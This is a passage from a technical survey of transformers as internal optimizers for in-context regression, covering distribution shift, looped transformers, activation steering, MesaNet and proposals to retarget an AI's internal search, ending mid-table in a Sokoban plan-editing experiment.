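On unfamiliar prompts, an internal optimizer may never reach the minimum of its objective. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or tasks seen in training and those encountered later. Testing a network under such shifts shows how far it can be trusted. It also helps identify the network's algorithm, because standard algorithms respond to shifts in known ways. The table covers noise-free linear prompts with at least as many examples as dimensions.

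| What changes | Exact least squares | Gradient descent with constants fixed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Input covariance | stays exact | can slow down or diverge |
| Target scale | predictions scale with the outputs | predictions scale with the outputs |
| Task family | exact for any linear task | can converge for any linear task |
| Context length | stays exact | the step can be too small or too large |
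| Number of steps | needs no steps | the error keeps falling if the step size is stable |

### Input covariance

The optimal single layer for 20 examples and curvatures of 1 and 0.01 has preconditioner entries of 0.91 and about 16.4. Suppose the curvature along the second axis rises from 0.01 to 1 in new prompts. If the prompt's S equals the new covariance, one step from zero gives an estimate 16.4 times the true weight along that axis. Each step multiplies the error there by 1 − 16.4 = −15.4, so after three steps the error is more than 3,600 times its starting size.

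The iteration is stable only if the product of the preconditioner entry and the curvature stays below 2. The curvature of the flat axis can therefore rise to 2/16.4 = 0.12, twelve times its training value. With the full inverse covariance, which has an entry of 100, it could only double. If the curvature of the steep axis instead fell from 1 to 0.01, the iteration would remain stable, but each step would remove only 0.9% of the error along that axis, so a network with a few layers would barely reduce it.

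A preconditioner computed from the context avoids both problems. When the curvature rises from 0.01 to 1, the matching entry of S⁻¹ falls from 100 to 1, so their product stays at 1. Newton–Schulz iteration computes such an inverse, but its starting estimate must also suit the prompt. If it starts from a fixed αI, it converges only if αλ is below 2 for the curvature λ on every axis. Starting from I/λmax requires dividing by the largest curvature, which depends on the current data.

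Linear attention cannot divide, so the range of data scales it can handle is always limited. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* proves this for networks with L layers of linear or ReLU attention. For any noise-free prompt, multiplying the example inputs and outputs by some factor between 1 and 2ᴸ makes the prediction wrong by at least a quarter of the correct value. With linear attention, the prediction is a polynomial in this factor that equals zero when the factor is zero. The correct answer doesn't depend on the factor, and a polynomial of limited degree cannot rise from zero and then stay near a constant over an arbitrarily wide range.

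The softmax network that Garg and colleagues trained had a similar weakness. They multiplied either the hidden weights or the inputs by a constant and measured the error after 40 examples. The error was 0.0006 at the original scale.

| Factor | Error with scaled weights | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

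Both changes multiply the outputs by the same factor, but only scaling the inputs changes the curvature. The error was 16 to 250 times larger with scaled inputs, as step sizes fixed in training would produce. Softmax is another possible cause, because larger inputs also raise the attention scores, which focuses attention more sharply.

Garg and colleagues also tested inputs whose covariance had eigenvalues proportional to 1/i², giving a condition number of 400. The network matched least squares for the first ten examples, then stopped improving. Fu and colleagues' network handled badly conditioned prompts with randomly rotated axes, but it had trained on such prompts. Training may produce a preconditioner that adapts to the context only if the training prompts require one.

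### Directions missing from training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, argue that known regression algorithms cannot explain how transformers generalize. They trained a GPT-2-style network on 20-dimensional regression with all inputs drawn from one fixed 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the orthogonal subspace. Least squares is exact after ten examples in either subspace, but the transformer did well in the training subspace and failed badly in the orthogonal one. Even on prompts like those in training, its error with many examples was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares.

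This rules out a general least-squares solver. It is weaker evidence against preconditioned gradient descent, because training never adjusted the weights that handle the missing directions. If no training input has a component along some axis, the training loss doesn't depend on the preconditioner entry for that axis, so the entry stays near its random initial value. The same applies to the matrix that first maps the inputs into the network. An optimizer could therefore work well in ten directions and receive distorted data from the other ten.

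Garg and colleagues trained their network on all 20 directions, and its results support this explanation. On inputs from random 10-dimensional subspaces, its error was 0.0014 after 20 examples, so confining a prompt to a subspace barely reduced its accuracy.

Hill and colleagues tested whether their network ran least squares on the part of each input inside the training subspace and ignored the rest. On queries that combined the two parts in varying proportions, the network's errors did not match this explanation. Leftover random weights could cause the mismatch by distorting the part outside the subspace instead of removing it.

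In another version, the inputs were unrestricted but the hidden weights w came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were similar, but here the training objective favors the failure. If w never has components outside the subspace during training, the predictor with the lowest expected error ignores those components.

Hill and colleagues could also recognize unfamiliar prompts from the network's activations. On prompts from the training subspace, the final-layer vectors varied mostly along the same two directions. The researchers measured how closely each prompt followed this pattern and fitted a 95% confidence region to familiar prompts. The region contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the orthogonal one. For a network trained on all 20 directions, it contained over 90% of both. Prompts that followed the pattern more closely also tended to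 have lower error, so researchers could use this measurement to flag unreliable predictions when the correct answer is unknown.

Covering every direction in training does not always prevent such failures. *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single softmax attention layer trained on inputs from a fixed set of perpendicular unit vectors. The trained layer looks up the examples whose input equals the query and returns their output. If the inputs instead come from a new set of perpendicular vectors that are also perpendicular to all the training vectors, then under the theory every attention score is zero and the layer does no better than random guessing.

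The layer can also fail even when the old and new vectors span the same space. Suppose the training vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the new ones are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For the query (1, 1)/√2, both scores are zero, so the layer averages the outputs of the two vectors. For the query (1, −1)/√2, it still favors the correct vector. Least squares would be exact for both queries. The layer fails on the first because the training vectors have equal components along (1, 1)/√2, so this direction did not help distinguish them and training left it out of the scores.

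### Target scale and numerical precision

Multiplying every output in a prompt by ten multiplies the least-squares weights by ten. It also multiplies the estimates from Newton–Schulz and from gradient descent started at zero by ten, after any number of steps, because those estimates are linear in the outputs. The squared error grows a hundredfold, but the error relative to the outputs stays the same.

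By contrast, the transformer that Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* generalized poorly to larger targets. It had 12 layers and solved noise-free systems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The singular values of each matrix ranged from 1 to 5, so the condition number of the least-squares problem was 25. When the researchers made the targets ten times as large, the mean squared error rose by a factor of about 10⁸. Scaling alone would raise the squared error by a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of about a million. A step size outside its stable range would not explain the remaining increase, since the matrices and their curvatures had not changed.

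Liu and colleagues also trained networks with up to 64 layers on systems of the same size. As depth increased, the error at first fell faster than gradient descent's, as Fu and colleagues had found. It then almost stopped falling. The error differed very little between 32 and 64 layers, and the best mean squared error was around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached an error about a million times lower, close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

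Multiplication seems to be part of the problem. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with errors of about 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers reached just 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues proved that one layer of single-head softmax attention cannot square numbers exactly for all inputs. An iterative algorithm built from such approximate products could stall at a limited precision, and could fail when larger targets push the products outside the range covered in training. These results still allow for an internal optimizer, but suggest that it would work only within a narrow range.

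Liu and colleagues' alternative to the transformer, BaseConv, replaces attention with convolutions and elementwise products, so it can compute polynomials directly. They trained a three-layer version to take one gradient step, then applied it repeatedly. It reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and its additional error on unfamiliar targets was about 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's.

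The models in this comparison differ in training as well as architecture. The researchers taught BaseConv the gradient step explicitly, while the transformer learned only from final answers. Even with the polynomial architecture, ordinary training stalled at an error of about 10⁻⁵ until the researchers reduced the noise from random batches. They did not get BaseConv to learn the whole algorithm from final answers.

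### New tasks

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the task space training has to cover. They used ten-layer transformers, prompts of 50 examples in ten dimensions, and hidden weight vectors of length 1. During training, all weight vectors lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction, so they formed a cap on the sphere of possible tasks.

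With noise-free outputs and caps narrower than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse on those outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well on the whole sphere. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised this threshold to around 135°.

In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a 120° cap contains about 94% of all tasks and a 135° cap more than 99%. The networks did generalize to tasks outside the training cap, but only when the cap already contained nearly all tasks.

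A standard regression algorithm would need much less variety. Even a narrow cap contains ten linearly independent weight vectors. If, for fixed inputs, a network's predictions are linear in the outputs and exact for those ten vectors, they are exact for every linear task. So if a network is very accurate inside a cap but fails outside it, either it responds nonlinearly to the outputs or extrapolation has magnified its small errors.

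With few examples, however, specialization helped networks trained on caps of up to about 90° predict tasks inside the cap better than least squares did, because they could rule out weight vectors that never occurred in training. With many examples, the network trained on a 15° cap did worse than least squares.

The predictor with the lowest expected error for a cap cannot converge on a task far outside it. Networks trained on wide enough caps beat this predictor on tasks nearly opposite the cap's center, so they had not learned exactly that predictor. Networks trained on caps of at least 45° also generalized to weight vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length 1.

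Generalization also depends on the number of training tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks from caps of different widths. Networks trained on few tasks did well only on those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap generalized within that cap, and only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap generalized to the whole sphere.

### Two tasks in one prompt

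A prompt can also switch tasks partway through. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two-dimensional linear functions and on quadratic functions (weighted sums of squared inputs), but never combined the two in one training prompt. The test prompts began with linear examples, continued with quadratic ones and ended with a quadratic query. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions were. Adding more quadratic examples improved the predictions, but with diminishing returns.

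A least-squares solver that fits all the examples together would behave in much the same way. If it uses the squared inputs, which are the right features for the query, the linear examples pull its estimate toward zero, as the false pairs did in von Oswald and colleagues' networks. With n₁ linear and n₂ quadratic examples, the estimate approaches n₂/(n₁ + n₂) times the correct weights in long prompts. With 10 examples of each kind, the squared error would be 25% of the error from always predicting zero, and it would fall to 11% if there were 20 quadratic examples instead of 10. Chance correlations would add to both figures.

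Interference is therefore compatible with an internal optimizer that works correctly on the wrong set of examples. But Rød and colleagues found that the order of training tasks mattered. Networks that trained only on the query's type of function in the second half of training recovered fastest, while those trained on a random mixture throughout were least robust. Fitting all the examples together would give the same result regardless of training order, so the networks probably differ in how they combine or select examples.

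### Longer and correlated contexts

A fixed step size can also suit only one prompt length. For standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions, the best single linear layer for 20 examples has a step size of 20/41, or about 0.49. Given 2,000 examples, the same layer would predict only about half the correct value. Its error would be 0.26, compared with 0.01 for a layer trained at that length. Given five examples, its error would be 1.26, worse than always predicting zero. A second step would help on long prompts, reducing the error at 2,000 examples from 0.26 to about 0.07.

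This calculation assumes that the layer averages over the examples. Plain linear attention computes a sum, so moving from 20 examples to 200 without adjusting the weights would also make the step ten times larger. The step size would be 4.9, well beyond the stability limit of about 2. Softmax attention takes an average, so it avoids this problem.

More examples also help less if they resemble one another. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, studied linear attention on prompts in which nearby inputs are correlated. Let Kᵢⱼ be the correlation between the inputs at positions i and j, and let k₂ be the sum of all the squared correlations divided by n. If the noise variance is σ² and the signal variance is 1, a prompt with n correlated examples is worth only

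n(1 + σ²)/(k₂ + σ²)

independent ones. The formula makes sense for a single gradient step, which uses the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. Chance correlations between input coordinates contribute a variance proportional to k₂/n to this average, while independent output noise contributes σ²/n. For example, if the correlation between neighboring inputs is 0.82 and decays exponentially with distance, k₂ is about 5. With a noise variance of 0.1, 100 such examples are worth about 21 independent ones.

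Linear attention loses accuracy on these correlated inputs because the layer cannot invert the prompt's own Gram matrix. Least squares on noise-free data would lose no accuracy, as long as the inputs still spanned every direction. The training prompts had the same correlations as the test prompts, so distribution shift does not explain the loss.

When the query was also correlated with the preceding inputs, the error fell much more for softmax attention than for linear attention, though it fell for both. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can give more weight to the examples most informative about the query. If so, the softmax networks may be doing something other than fitting one linear model to the whole prompt.

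### Running a looped transformer for more steps

A looped transformer applies the same layer or group of layers repeatedly, so every step uses the same constants, and researchers can change the number of steps after training.

Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that training can find a multi-step algorithm in a looped transformer. Their model repeats one linear attention layer L times, with weights restricted so that each pass performs a preconditioned gradient step. When the inputs have covariance C and the hidden weights have covariance C⁻¹, the network with the lowest training loss takes L steps with a preconditioner close to C⁻¹. When C is the identity, gradient flow provably gets close to this solution. For transformers with separate layers, Ahn and colleagues had proved only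 that such networks are in effect critical points of the training loss.

The proof that C⁻¹ is nearly optimal requires extremely long prompts, with

√n ≥ 8Ld²·4ᴸ.

In ten dimensions, that means more than 600 million examples per prompt for two loops and about 17 trillion for five. In experiments, training reached nearly the same solution with far shorter prompts, including some with fewer examples than dimensions.

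Later work obtained stronger results. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) notes that a single gradient step already achieves a loss of order d²/n, which is lower than the bound Gatmiry and colleagues proved for any number of loops. It proves that two or more loops do better than one step and that on the order of log d loops are enough for a very small loss. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that, on a closely related task, the number of examples need not grow exponentially with the number of loops. On well-conditioned prompts, a looped linear transformer can reach an error proportional to exp(−T/2κ) after T loops.

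Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that the trained network's error on a new prompt shrinks as the number of loops grows, if the curvature in every direction is more than zero and less than about twice its training value. This is the same stability limit of 2, applied to the preconditioner C⁻¹. In their experiments, networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when they ran for many more, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts with a different covariance.

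Networks with separate weights in each layer can be much less robust. Suppose each training prompt has a curvature of either 1 or 8, equal in all directions. A two-layer network can use step sizes of 1 and 1/8, so that one layer removes all the error on prompts with curvature 1 and the other does so on prompts with curvature 8. At a curvature of 4.5, however, the two steps multiply the error by (1 − 4.5)(1 − 4.5/8) ≈ −1.53, which is worse than making no update.

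A looped network has to use one step size for both curvatures. With a step size of 2/9, each loop multiplies the error by 7/9 at curvature 1 and by −7/9 at curvature 8. The network needs about 20 loops to reduce the squared error to 0.00004 of its starting value, but it does at least as well at any curvature in between. *On the Role of Depth and Looping* proves that the error of a network with separate layers can grow exponentially with depth after a tiny distribution shift, while looped networks stay accurate if the training prompts include enough high curvatures in every direction. In its experiments, looped networks were more robust whether training used two, five or nine curvatures.

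In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a single GPT-2-style layer with softmax attention, applied in a loop, on the 20-dimensional task of Garg and colleagues. It matched the 12-layer network with one twelfth of the parameters. After training with 30 loops, its prediction stayed stable when the researchers ran it for more loops.

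This stability depended on two choices. First, Yang and colleagues added the original prompt to the layer's input at every loop. Without this, the network soon diverged beyond the trained number of loops. Second, they settled on 20 loops and measured the loss over the last 15, so training rewarded predictions that stayed accurate. Networks trained with too few loops also tended to diverge later. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their single layer for just one step, so its training did not reward lasting accuracy. Learned optimizers trained on short runs can fail in a similar way.

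### An algorithm with a limited range or a fit to the training data

A network that fails on unfamiliar prompts may be running a real algorithm with constants that suit only some problems, or it may have fitted the training distribution in a way that merely resembles an algorithm on familiar prompts. These explanations lead to different predictions. If the network is running an algorithm, we can measure its constants on familiar prompts and use them to predict where and how it will fail on others.

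The evidence that trained networks run a real optimization algorithm is strongest for small linear attention networks. Their update rules explain why they diverge, and looped versions can run for many more steps than they were trained to. The evidence from softmax networks is more mixed. Garg and colleagues' network was much more sensitive to the scale of the inputs than to the scale of the weights, as gradient descent would be. But the failures on larger targets and outside narrow caps are hard to reconcile with standard regression algorithms, because those algorithms are linear in the outputs.

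Researchers can test this linearity by keeping a prompt's inputs fixed and running the network with two different sets of outputs, then with the sum of the two sets. For least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero, Newton–Schulz and GD++, the third prediction equals the sum of the first two, so a different result would rule out all of them. Passing the test would not prove that the network optimizes anything, since the lookup layer that Deng and colleagues analyze is also linear in the outputs.

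A more specific test would gradually raise the curvature λ along one axis. If every step uses the same preconditioner entry p, the fraction of the error left after L steps is (1 − pλ)ᴸ. With p = 16.4, the error should vanish at a curvature of about 0.06, return to its starting size at 0.12 and grow rapidly after that. Researchers could estimate p on familiar prompts and predict this curve before measuring it. They would have no reason to expect the same curve from a network that had only fitted its training data.

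Researchers could also try to repair the failure. If the steps are too large, multiplying each update by a suitable constant should restore convergence, as a factor of 0.75 did for von Oswald and colleagues. At p = 16.4 and a curvature of 1, the factor would have to be below 0.12. Scaling the updates would not help if the network had never learned to represent the inputs, as in the directions missing from Hill and colleagues' training data. It should not help with Liu and colleagues' larger targets either, because larger targets don't change the safe step size. If it did help, that network's step size would have to depend on the outputs, for example through the attention scores.

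## Ways to steer an internal optimizer

Rescaling the updates is only one way to steer an internal optimizer. Researchers could edit its data, its step size or preconditioner, its starting point, or its objective.

| Edit | Where it sits in the one-layer construction | Effect once the optimizer has converged |
|---|---|---|
| Data | inputs and outputs in the prompt | moves the minimum |
| Step size or preconditioner | value–projection and key–query products | none, if the process stays stable |
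| Starting point | output slots of the query and the examples | none, except in directions the examples don't cover |
| Objective | how the layer computes and combines errors | usually moves the minimum |

A network with few layers stops before it converges, so all four edits can change its predictions.

### Changing the data with a tuned separator

The networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on dynamical systems did poorly on regression prompts because they also fitted each output to the unrelated input after it. The researchers tried to correct this with prompt tuning, in which gradient descent adjusts a few input vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. They trained a single vector, z, on the regression error and placed it between examples (x₁, y₁, z, x₂, y₂, z and so on), which reduced the error considerably. They then trained a second vector, a prefix placed once at the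 start of the prompt, and predictions after the first few examples seemed to improve further.

The separator most plausibly changed the data, since it splits up the false pairs, but a short calculation suggests that this is not enough. Each false pair (yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) becomes two pairs, (yᵢ, z) and (z, xᵢ₊₁). To fit the pairs (yᵢ, z), the model Φ would have to map every yᵢ to the same vector z, and because the yᵢ average to zero, the best linear model for these pairs is zero. The pairs (z, xᵢ₊₁) affect Φ only along the direction of z. Least squares on all the pairs would therefore still approach half the correct matrix in nearly every direction, as it did without the separator.

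The network must also give the pairs (yᵢ, z) less weight, and layer normalization could do this. If z has a large norm, normalizing the position that holds both z and a copy of yᵢ shrinks the copy. A key one tenth as long contributes one hundredth as much to the Gram matrix, so the pair would almost drop out of the objective.

The separator might instead have enlarged the step, because doubling every prediction would also correct a model half the right size. However, this doubling would also double the random errors that false pairs cause in short prompts. Comparing the induced weights with and without the separator could distinguish the two explanations.

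The prefix is harder to classify. It helped most with few examples, as a better starting point would, but one vector cannot specify a whole starting matrix. It may instead signal that the prompt contains a regression task.

The most direct way to change the data is to add examples. When von Oswald and colleagues put a second regression task after the first in the same prompt, the networks learned the second task too, although they had never trained on such prompts.

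### Changing the step size in one layer

In the one-layer construction, the product of the value matrix and the final projection contains the step size η as a factor. Multiplying this product by c changes the step size to cη without changing the starting point or the data. The stability condition for a stack of identical layers therefore becomes cηλmax < 2.

The earlier prompt with three examples had curvatures of 1 and 1/3, a step size of 1 and a correct answer of 3. The table gives the prediction for this prompt at different values of c.

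| c | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.97 |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | −0.42 | −83.5 |

With c = 1.5, the first layer's prediction is exactly right only because the errors along the two axes happen to cancel for this query. With c = 2, the prediction eventually alternates between about 1.5 and 4.5, and with larger values of c it diverges. A single layer can't diverge, but too large a step can still make its prediction worse than taking no step.

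Changing the key–query product edits the preconditioner. In linear attention, multiplying that product by c also multiplies the step size by c. In softmax attention, the same scaling makes the attention weights more or less concentrated, so the value–projection product is better for controlling the step size.

In a GD++ network, the same product also controls how the layer transforms the inputs. The version that Vladymyrov and colleagues analyzed multiplies the steepest direction of the data by 1 − γλmax = 2/3. Scaling the whole product by 3 would make this factor zero and erase that direction, so later layers could no longer fit it. To avoid this, a researcher would have to scale only the part of the product that writes to the output slots.

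### Changing the starting point

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction for predicting the next vector sₜ₊₁ uses the starting model Φ₀ in two places. Each position holds the initial prediction Φ₀sₜ, and the value–projection product contains −ηΦ₀, which the layer uses to compute the starting model's errors. Changing Φ₀ in both places makes gradient descent start from a different model. The effect of this change shrinks with each step, like any other error, but does not shrink in directions that the examples don't cover.

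If researchers changed only the initial predictions, the layer would still compute the old model's errors and add the same correction, so the full change would reach the output no matter how many examples the prompt contained.

Trained single layers use a learned starting model, Φ₀. Von Oswald and colleagues compare this to model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network's initial weights so that a few gradient steps adapt it to a new task. Fitting Φ₀ to a trained layer is evidence that the layer has a starting model, but researchers would have to edit Φ₀ to find out how well it can be used to steer the layer.

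### Activation steering as a change in belief

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is often the average activation on prompts that show a behavior minus the average on contrasting prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as a change in the model's prior belief. Examples in the prompt then add evidence to that prior.

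Let N be the number of examples of a behavior and m the strength of steering. Their formula for the log odds that the model shows the behavior is

am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ,

where b is the log prior odds without steering, a measures the effect of the steering vector, and γ and α describe how evidence accumulates. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues had used a similar power law for the effect of training steps.

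Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering (m = 0), the model needs 36 examples before the behavior becomes more likely than not. With m = 1 it needs 16, and with m = 2 it needs only 4. The same increase in m also changes the probability more near this threshold. Raising m from 0 to 2 increases the probability from 0.2% to 12% with no examples, but from 12% to 88% with 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples. The tasks tested whether the model would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona's answer became more likely than not, with a correlation of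 0.97.

This is strong evidence that steering and examples have additive effects on the log odds within the range tested. The evidence that steering changes a prior is weaker, because adding a constant to the log odds just before the output would produce the same curves. The formula also doesn't specify which algorithm combines the evidence, so it could fit even if the model had no internal optimizer.

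The effect broke down at large steering strengths, usually held in only one or a few layers, and was absent in some models. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts and considered only whether one behavior was present or absent. Steering one concept can also affect others. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model toward sadness changed its belief in anger.

### Building the objective into a layer

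Instead of editing an optimizer that training happened to produce, researchers can design a layer around a chosen objective. The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced along with their work on next-token prediction, finds the linear model Φₜ that minimizes

½ Σᵢ |vᵢ − Φkᵢ|² + ½μ|Φ|², with i running from 1 to t,

where the keys kᵢ are the inputs, the values vᵢ are the outputs, and μ is a learned penalty. The layer applies this model to the query qₜ, so its output is

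Φₜqₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)Rₜqₜ, where Rₜ = (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + μI)⁻¹.

If μ is very large, Rₜ is close to I/μ, and the layer reduces to linear attention apart from a constant.

Computing a new inverse for every token would be expensive. However, each token adds only one term to the sum inside the inverse, so the layer can update the previous result with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (Rₜ₋₁kₜ)(Rₜ₋₁kₜ)ᵀ / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ), starting from R₀ = I/μ.

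In one dimension with μ = 0.25, R₀ is 4. After a key of 1, it falls to 4 − 16/5 = 0.8. If the value was 0.5, the fitted weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the ridge regression solution.

The update adds two vector–matrix and two vector–vector products per token to the work of standard attention. During prediction, memory use does not grow with prompt length. But the updates must run one after another, which makes training slow on chips built for parallel work.

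On the synthetic sequences, a network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer did better than softmax transformers with seven attention layers. This fits the theory that the first softmax layer forms the training pairs and later layers slowly approach a least-squares solution. But a purpose-built solver would do well on these tasks whether or not ordinary transformers use the same method.

### MesaNet and its adjustable solver

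Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, adapted the layer for language models with up to a billion parameters. Their version gives older pairs less weight through learned forget gates, which made the recursive update numerically unstable. It therefore replaces that update with conjugate gradient. Let Hₜ be the weighted sum of the products kᵢkᵢᵀ, let Gₜ be the matching sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ, and let Λ be a diagonal matrix of learned penalties. The layer solves

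(Hₜ + Λ)z = qₜ

for z and outputs Gₜz. Different positions can be solved in parallel. With zero solver steps, z equals qₜ and the layer is gated linear attention, which is linear attention with forget gates.

The researchers trained all the models on the same 50 billion tokens, with a billion parameters each and the same basic architecture. The table compares MesaNet, which used 30 solver steps, with a transformer and with three models whose layers do less optimization. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns show average benchmark scores in percent. "Long-range reasoning" covers tasks on which models did better when they could attend to more of the text.

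| Model | What the layer does for each token | Perplexity | Long-range reasoning | Recall from the prompt | Word unscrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | adds the new pair to a running sum | 10.99 | 44.3 | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | one gradient step on the new pair | 11.01 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | the same, with forgetting | 10.89 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | refits all pairs, with forgetting | 10.83 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
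| Transformer | softmax attention | – | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet's improvement over Gated DeltaNet is small except on recall and unscrambling. MesaNet matched the transformer's average perplexity over six text collections, but it was better early in a sequence and worse later. The transformer was much better at recall, which is unsurprising because it keeps every past token, while MesaNet compresses the past into two fixed-size matrices per head.

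The solver's accuracy can be adjusted after training. With a stopping tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the model performed as well as with 30 fixed steps but used about nine on average. Cutting the steps equally everywhere mainly hurt predictions late in the sequence. In nearly every layer, one or two heads had condition numbers that grew with the length of the text, while the others stayed easy to solve. A tolerance lets the layer run more steps on the difficult heads, and loosening it lowers accuracy about equally at all positions.

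MesaNet's main disadvantage is the extra computation, because each solver step takes roughly as much arithmetic as a whole linear attention layer. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues suggest starting the solver from the solution at the previous position. If the solver runs to convergence, a better starting point would save steps without changing the answer.

### Why a layer's objective is not the network's goal

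MesaNet's layers minimize a known formula, but training determines the keys, values and queries that go into it. Each head therefore solves a different regression problem, and the formula doesn't show whether a network uses the solutions to translate, for example, or to deceive.

Even making a layer maximize its objective instead of minimizing it can have little effect on performance if the model is trained that way. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied layers that contain a small network. As each layer reads its input, it trains this network by gradient descent to turn keys into values. They reversed the sign of these updates, so that the layer made the network worse at this task, and retrained the models from scratch. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's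 accuracy went from 79.3% to 79.6%.

When the inner loss is −v·f(k), reversing the gradient has the same effect as replacing v with −v, so training can compensate by learning value weights with the opposite sign. More generally, Liu, Elflein and colleagues proved that if the inner network ends in a linear layer, the whole update is a form of linear attention, with the inner gradients acting as values.

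They also gave already trained models more inner gradient steps, which lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. This is weaker evidence that the inner objective is irrelevant, because the rest of the network had adapted to the original number of steps. In MesaNet, which was trained with a nearly exact solver, reducing the number of steps too far made predictions worse. A lower inner loss is therefore useful only if the surrounding network has learned to use the more accurate solution.

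### Redirecting a search process

If a network did contain a general search process with a replaceable target, changing that target would be the most powerful way to steer it. Alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) proposed this approach in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The proposal assumes that the AI develops an internal concept of something worth aiming for, such as what its user intends, and a search process that works for many goals. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

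Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, since people would set the internal objective directly. The problem of choosing the right target would remain. He expects researchers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and to repeat the edit during training. He also doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic.

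In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the systems that matter will work this way. He argued that search takes a lot of compute, so an efficient system might consider only a few plans, and its behavior would then depend mostly on how it generated them. A\* search, for example, uses a heuristic to estimate how far each option is from the goal. If the goal changed but the heuristic didn't, the search would explore the wrong options. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose evaluation rules are specialized for winning and would help little if the new goal were to own as many pawns as possible.

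Wentworth replied that a general search process could generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance, which is a useful heuristic for any destination. He also clarified that only the outermost search would need a new target, since it could still set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that this design was plausible but still expected real systems to be more specialized. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) challenges the other assumption, arguing that the AI's concepts of what people care about could be very fuzzy.

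The regression networks offer some support to both sides. Lutz and colleagues extracted a rule called EAGLE, in which the part that improves the conditioning uses only the example inputs. The outputs are a separate block, so replacing them makes the same solver fit a different function, but this changes only the data. The squared-error objective is implicit in the way the layers multiply errors by inputs, not stored in one place, so minimizing absolute error instead would require new operations throughout the network. A fixed preconditioner resembles one of Stockfish's specialized rules because it works well only for problems like those in training.

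### Editing plans in a Sokoban agent

The closest experimental test of Wentworth's idea comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network trained to play the game without a built-in planning algorithm. Probes could still read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The planned routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before moving.

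To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the activations where the long route began. The edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each test used 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

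| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
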